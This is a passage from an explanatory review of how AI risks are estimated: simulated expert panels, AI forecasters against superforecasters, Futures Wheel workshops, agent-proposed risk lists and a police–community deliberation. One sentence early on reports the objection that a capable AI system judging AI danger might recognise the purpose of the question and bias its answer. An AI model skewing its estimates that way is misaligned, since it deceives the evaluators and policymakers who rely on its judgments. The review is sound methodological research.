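If the correlation between simulated experts is 0.9, a value chosen for illustration, five of them provide as much information as 1.09 independent experts, and 500 provide as much as 1.11. Human experts also share sources and colleagues, but they have experiences that nobody wrote down. A simulated expert has no memories of its own, even if its persona is described as a veteran of cyberattacks. In the pilot, one human expert raised an estimate after recalling how far capable attackers had gone to avoid a certain type of defence.

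Using models from two companies helps, but the models may have learned from much of the same text. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For 2050 under high warming, the GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 panels both had medians of about 65 millimetres, while the human median was 120 millimetres. Anyone who treated the two models' results as independent evidence would have been far too confident in the lower figure, or at least in its disagreement with the humans. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

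Jackson and colleagues also object that AI systems would be helping to judge how dangerous AI systems are. A sufficiently capable system might recognise why it was being asked and bias its answer. Policymakers may also trust a simulated panel less than a human one, even if the simulated panel is more accurate.

For now, simulated panels seem most useful for deciding which estimates most need human attention. If an estimate barely changes when an organiser rewords the question or switches the language model, it may need only a quick human check. The number of attackers should go to a full human panel, because simulated panels disagree with humans and with each other about it. Organisers should not treat a narrow spread of estimates within a simulated panel as a sign of confidence.

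### How AI forecasters compare with skilled humans

Language models are now good forecasters on ordinary questions, which gives some reason to trust simulated panels more. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans at predicting whether specific events will happen. Most of the leading systems come from specialised start-ups, and general-purpose models are about six months behind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes similar progress on the institute's own benchmark.

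AI systems improved quickly at forecasting. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters led them by 20 points. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in a tournament in early 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 1.25 points per question. A lead that size would arise by chance about one time in four.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what such results mean. It argues in *Not So Fast* that sports databases or climate records can settle many of the benchmark's questions, and that the AI systems may be copying prices from prediction markets. The company has a financial interest in this dispute, but its objection matters for risk models because no database or market price exists for the success rate of an attack that uses a hypothetical AI.

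Risk models also rely on conditional questions, which are harder to answer. An expert on a cyber panel estimates how likely an attack would be to succeed if attackers had a certain AI. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute is now using a strategy game to study the problem, since researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the results differ.

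Alexander writes that skilled humans and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. SaferAI partly avoids this error by telling its panel what the AI can do instead of asking when it will be able to do it. A human panel and a simulated one could still both underestimate how much a new ability would help an attacker, and their agreement would then make the wrong estimate look confirmed.

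## Foresight workshops that decide which risks are considered

The cybersecurity experts estimated the steps of an attack that SaferAI had already chosen. In a foresight workshop, participants draw up the list of risks themselves, so who takes part can affect the result before anyone gives a probability. Suppose one panel thinks of four independent ways AI could cause a disaster, and another thinks of the same four plus two more. If both panels give each one a 1% chance, the first panel's total chance of disaster is 3.9% and the second's is 5.9%, even though they agree on the four they share.

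### What two hospital teams left out

Hospitals sometimes use failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team maps a process step by step, lists the ways each step could fail and scores them. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two such lists with what had actually gone wrong. The teams, in two English hospitals, analysed the use of two antibiotics. The organisers invited 70 members of staff, and 14 took part.

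The hospitals' reporting system contained 22 relevant incidents from the previous three years. Nine were of types that the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses, the most frequently reported problem. A senior doctor who reviewed the lists pointed out other gaps, such as failures to check for allergies. The sample is small and staff don't report everything, but anyone estimating total risk from those lists would in effect have given missed doses a probability of zero.

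Whoever writes the first draft of a list also has a lot of influence. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy, a facilitator sent the team a list of 34 possible failures. When the team met, it removed two and added four, so 32 of the final 36 came from the facilitator. The draft may have been very good, or it may have discouraged the team from looking further.

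### The Futures Wheel

Jerome Glenn invented the Futures Wheel in 1971 as a structured way to brainstorm about consequences. *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) describes the steps. A group writes a trend or event in the middle of a page and asks what would follow from it. The answers form a ring around the centre. The group then sets the original topic aside and asks what each answer would lead to, which produces a second ring, and later a third. For a companionship chatbot, a group might write that lonely people will talk to it every evening, then that they will see their friends less, and then that more of them will need professional help if the service shuts down.

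Some groups write every idea on the futures wheel and edit it later. Others follow a "rule of unanimity", under which an idea goes on the wheel only if everyone finds it plausible. The rule keeps out wild speculation, but it also makes larger groups less likely to accept a given risk. If nine people in ten would find a risk plausible, a random group of six will accept it 53% of the time and a group of 12 only 28% of the time. Without the rule, larger groups produce longer lists. A risk that only one person in ten would think of will come up in 47% of groups of six and 72% of groups of 12.

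Glenn accepts that the futures wheel is no better than the collective judgment of the people using it. He also warns that a wheel can make it hard to tell which consequences are more likely, so a group that wants probabilities has to estimate them separately.

### Eight workshops on AI companions

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, used a list of 244 distinct risks from AI companions, which 45 people had produced in eight workshops. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) held the workshops for their study *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* and recruited participants through mailing lists and posters in Cambridge, Oxford and London.

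Zhou and colleagues use the term "AI practitioners" loosely for the 45 participants. About 37% worked in companies, 43% were researchers and 20% were students. Sixty per cent worked in or studied computing, AI or data science, compared with 13% in health and life sciences. All of them had degrees and used AI companions. The published age groups include only one person aged 45 or over. Some participants represented civil society groups that protect vulnerable people, but a workshop of parents, older users or people who refuse to use companions might have produced a different list of risks.

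The instructions also shaped the list. Govers and colleagues told participants to think like developers at the company that made the chatbot, and to name risks that a development team could realistically address. The risks had to be specific, such as "sycophantic relationships with the companion" rather than "mental health". This is sensible for a company that wants to fix its product, but it gave participants a reason to leave out a race between companies, which a development team can't fix. Some broad risks still got onto the list, including the difficulty of passing effective laws, but none of the 20 risks that Zhou and colleagues reproduce from it is about competition making developers less careful.

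They describe the workshops as starting from a blank slate. However, Govers and colleagues gave some of their companion workshops an AI tool that could suggest risks. Fewer than eight seem to have run without it, so at least one of the eight workshops seems to have used it, and some of the 244 risks may have come from a language model.

### Risks proposed by AI agents

The simulated panels in the cybersecurity studies gave probabilities for risks that people had chosen. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026), AI agents instead proposed the risks, using the Futures Wheel. They considered four products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying.

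Each run used six agents based on the same language model. The researchers gave each agent a different attitude towards AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. The agents traced consequences through three rounds without seeing one another's answers, and the researchers repeated the process 30 times for each product. The agents produced an average of 86 consequences for the toy and 110 for the griefbot, which the researchers condensed into 27 and 47 distinct risks. Pessimistic agents listed mostly risks, while optimistic ones contributed more benefits. In a pilot without assigned attitudes, more than 90% of the third-round consequences were risks.

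Forty-two experts and 42 laypeople each filled in a Futures Wheel individually, some with the option of using AI. Without AI, the experts came up with 7 to 17 risks per product and the laypeople with 14 to 20. Experts who could use AI came up with 23 to 32.

Other experts then rated the risks without knowing where they came from. They judged 97% of the agents' griefbot risks to be systemic, meaning the effects would spread widely through society, compared with 12% of those that human experts had proposed without AI. They rated the human experts' risks as less novel, but more likely and more severe.

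The agents may have done better on systemic risks largely because their instructions defined a systemic consequence and asked for one in the third round. In response, they wrote about courts worldwide being overwhelmed by lawsuits over AI avatars. Govers and colleagues found the opposite in their workshops, where people suggested risks that were more systemic and longer-term than the AI tool's. Their tool had different instructions, so what an organiser asks for may matter more than whether the participants are people or AI.

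Fröhling and colleagues also interviewed seven senior specialists about the three less mature products. The specialists thought the lists were broad, but they set aside some risks as too generic or not plausibly caused by the product. One doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse. The specialists added 19 risks. For example, a child might tell the toy that someone is hurting them, and neither the school nor the police would find out. The agents had listed no environmental harms, but the specialists raised the problem of electronic waste from discarded toys.

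### How the list changes as stakeholders are added

Some risks come up regardless of who is invited. In *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), news consumers, technology developers and content creators wrote scenarios about generative AI in the news. All three groups raised disinformation and threats to jobs, which were already prominent in public debate. Consumers wrote more about well-being, developers brought their own perspective on safety, and content creators described threats to the quality of journalism in detail that the other groups did not give. Adding a group seems to change mainly which less familiar risks are listed.

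Zhou and colleagues studied this with simulated stakeholders. They started with either five roles (developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators) or about 30 more specific ones. In some versions, each simulated stakeholder could add others whom the chatbot would affect. The table gives scores out of five for the version that prioritised risks from stakeholders who linked otherwise separate groups.

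| Simulated stakeholders | Overall quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Five roles | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| About 30 roles | 3.73 | 3.12 |
| Five roles, plus others they named | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| About 30 roles, plus others they named | 3.94 | 3.42 |

Using more roles improved the scores, but the choice of starting roles made little difference once those roles could name others. A simulated parent raised the risk that relying on the chatbot would hold back real relationships, and a simulated pharmacist raised the risk of misunderstood medication instructions. A simulated product manager raised concerns about compatibility with existing systems.

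Zhou and colleagues scored a simulated stakeholder's risk only if it matched one of the 244 from the workshops, and only 108 of those workshop risks had a match. This scoring rule is a serious weakness because a risk that nobody in the workshops had thought of received no score, however original. The results therefore show that a wider set of roles recovers more of the highly rated human ideas, but not that it finds risks that people missed.

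The second experiment randomly varied which list of risks teams read first. Eleven teams of young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, filled in a Futures Wheel about AI companions. Before starting, five teams read risks from the workshops, and six read the same number of risks from the simulated stakeholders.

| Average number of risks per team | Workshop list | Simulated stakeholders' list |
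|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Failures and limitations of the AI system | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Privacy and security | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The last two rows count risks by subject, across all the rings. With only 11 teams, one or two unusually productive teams could account for much of the difference in totals. The difference in subjects looks like anchoring. As published, the simulated stakeholders' list contained ten technical risks and the workshop list six, and the teams that had read about more technical failures then listed more of them. A longer list is not necessarily better, and nobody checked whether the extra risks were realistic.

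### Police and community representatives in mixed groups

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day UK workshop with 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics. Six mixed groups, reshuffled at midday, discussed 13 police uses of AI with a focus on racial bias. They could rate each use green (low risk), amber (acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks) or red (unacceptable). The organisers, rather than the participants, had compiled the list of uses, inviting suggestions from the team behind a national police plan on race and then adding others from published research.

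Participants could still challenge how the organisers had framed a use. All four groups that rated tools for predicting who will reoffend marked them red, because they objected to the idea itself and not just to how police might carry it out. Participants suggested asking instead what would help a person not to reoffend, which would lead to a different list of risks. All three groups that rated facial recognition on live video marked it amber, though it has attracted far more public controversy than the prediction tools.

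Jorgensen and colleagues say participants rejected three uses outright, but the groups were split between amber and red on two of them. Ratings of automatic transcription and translation of calls and interviews ranged from green to red. The organisers had tried to give every group a similar mix of participants, so this spread suggests chance had a large influence, as it did with medical panels recruited in the same way.

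Because every group was mixed, the workshop can't show directly what mixing changed. The groups' worksheets include concerns that a purely technical review could easily miss, such as the perception of Black women as less vulnerable, which could distort predictions of who will become a victim of crime. But each group filled in its worksheets together and nobody recorded the conversations, so it is impossible to tell who raised which concern. Jorgensen and colleagues note that their participants accepted more uses of AI than officers in an earlier Scottish study. That study used interviews instead of group ratings, so the results are only roughly comparable.

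Participants in the mixed groups were not equally confident. Some community representatives were conscious of their lack of technical knowledge and needed encouragement to speak. Many of the police knew no more about AI but did not seem to need as much encouragement. The organisers' impression was that everyone was participating fully by the end of the day, but only seven people answered the follow-up survey.

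All the groups also discussed the uses in the same order, and Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the ratings. A group that had just found biased arrest data behind one tool might look for the same flaw in the next, and a tired group might repeat its last rating. As in the malware pilot, varying the order between groups would have let the organisers measure any such effect.

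### Accuracy and legitimacy

One reason to invite the people a technology will affect is that they may know things others don't, which would make the list of risks more accurate. Researchers could test this by having groups with and without affected people list risks, then comparing each list with the problems that later occur, much as Shebl and colleagues compared the hospital lists with reported incidents. None of these AI workshops made that comparison.

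The argument from legitimacy is that people whom the police may stop because of a computer's mistake have a claim to be heard before the police adopt the system, even if their presence improves nobody's forecast. Jorgensen and colleagues mix this argument with the one about results when they say that designers should include marginalised people because this is likely to lead to better outcomes for everyone. If better outcomes were the only reason to invite them, an organiser could stop inviting them as soon as a study found no improvement.

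Legitimacy also explains why simulated stakeholders can't replace real ones. An agent could not consent on a community's behalf even if it predicted the community's answers perfectly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their agents lack the authority of affected communities, and say that nobody should submit the agents' output to regulators in place of real testimony.

But people can have a right to be heard without knowing how likely a risk is. Someone who was wrongfully arrested has a strong claim to help decide whether misidentification belongs on the list of risks and how much of it is tolerable, but may know nothing about a particular system's error rate. The distinction mattered in March 2026, when Essex Police paused live facial recognition after a study found that it performed differently for Black people. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, a setting that prevented false identifications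 of Black people also made the system more likely to miss wanted people who were not Black. Tests can measure how often each error occurs, but people have to judge which is worse.

Legitimacy also depends on how organisers choose the representatives. Most of the community representatives at the policing workshop already worked with the police on reform, so people who reject such cooperation were absent. Jorgensen and colleagues warn police forces and vendors not to cite the workshop as proof that communities have been consulted. A random sample, as in a deliberative poll, would stop organisers from picking the representatives, but a small sample can easily miss the people with most at stake. A group making up 4% of the population would be absent from about 29% of random samples of 30.
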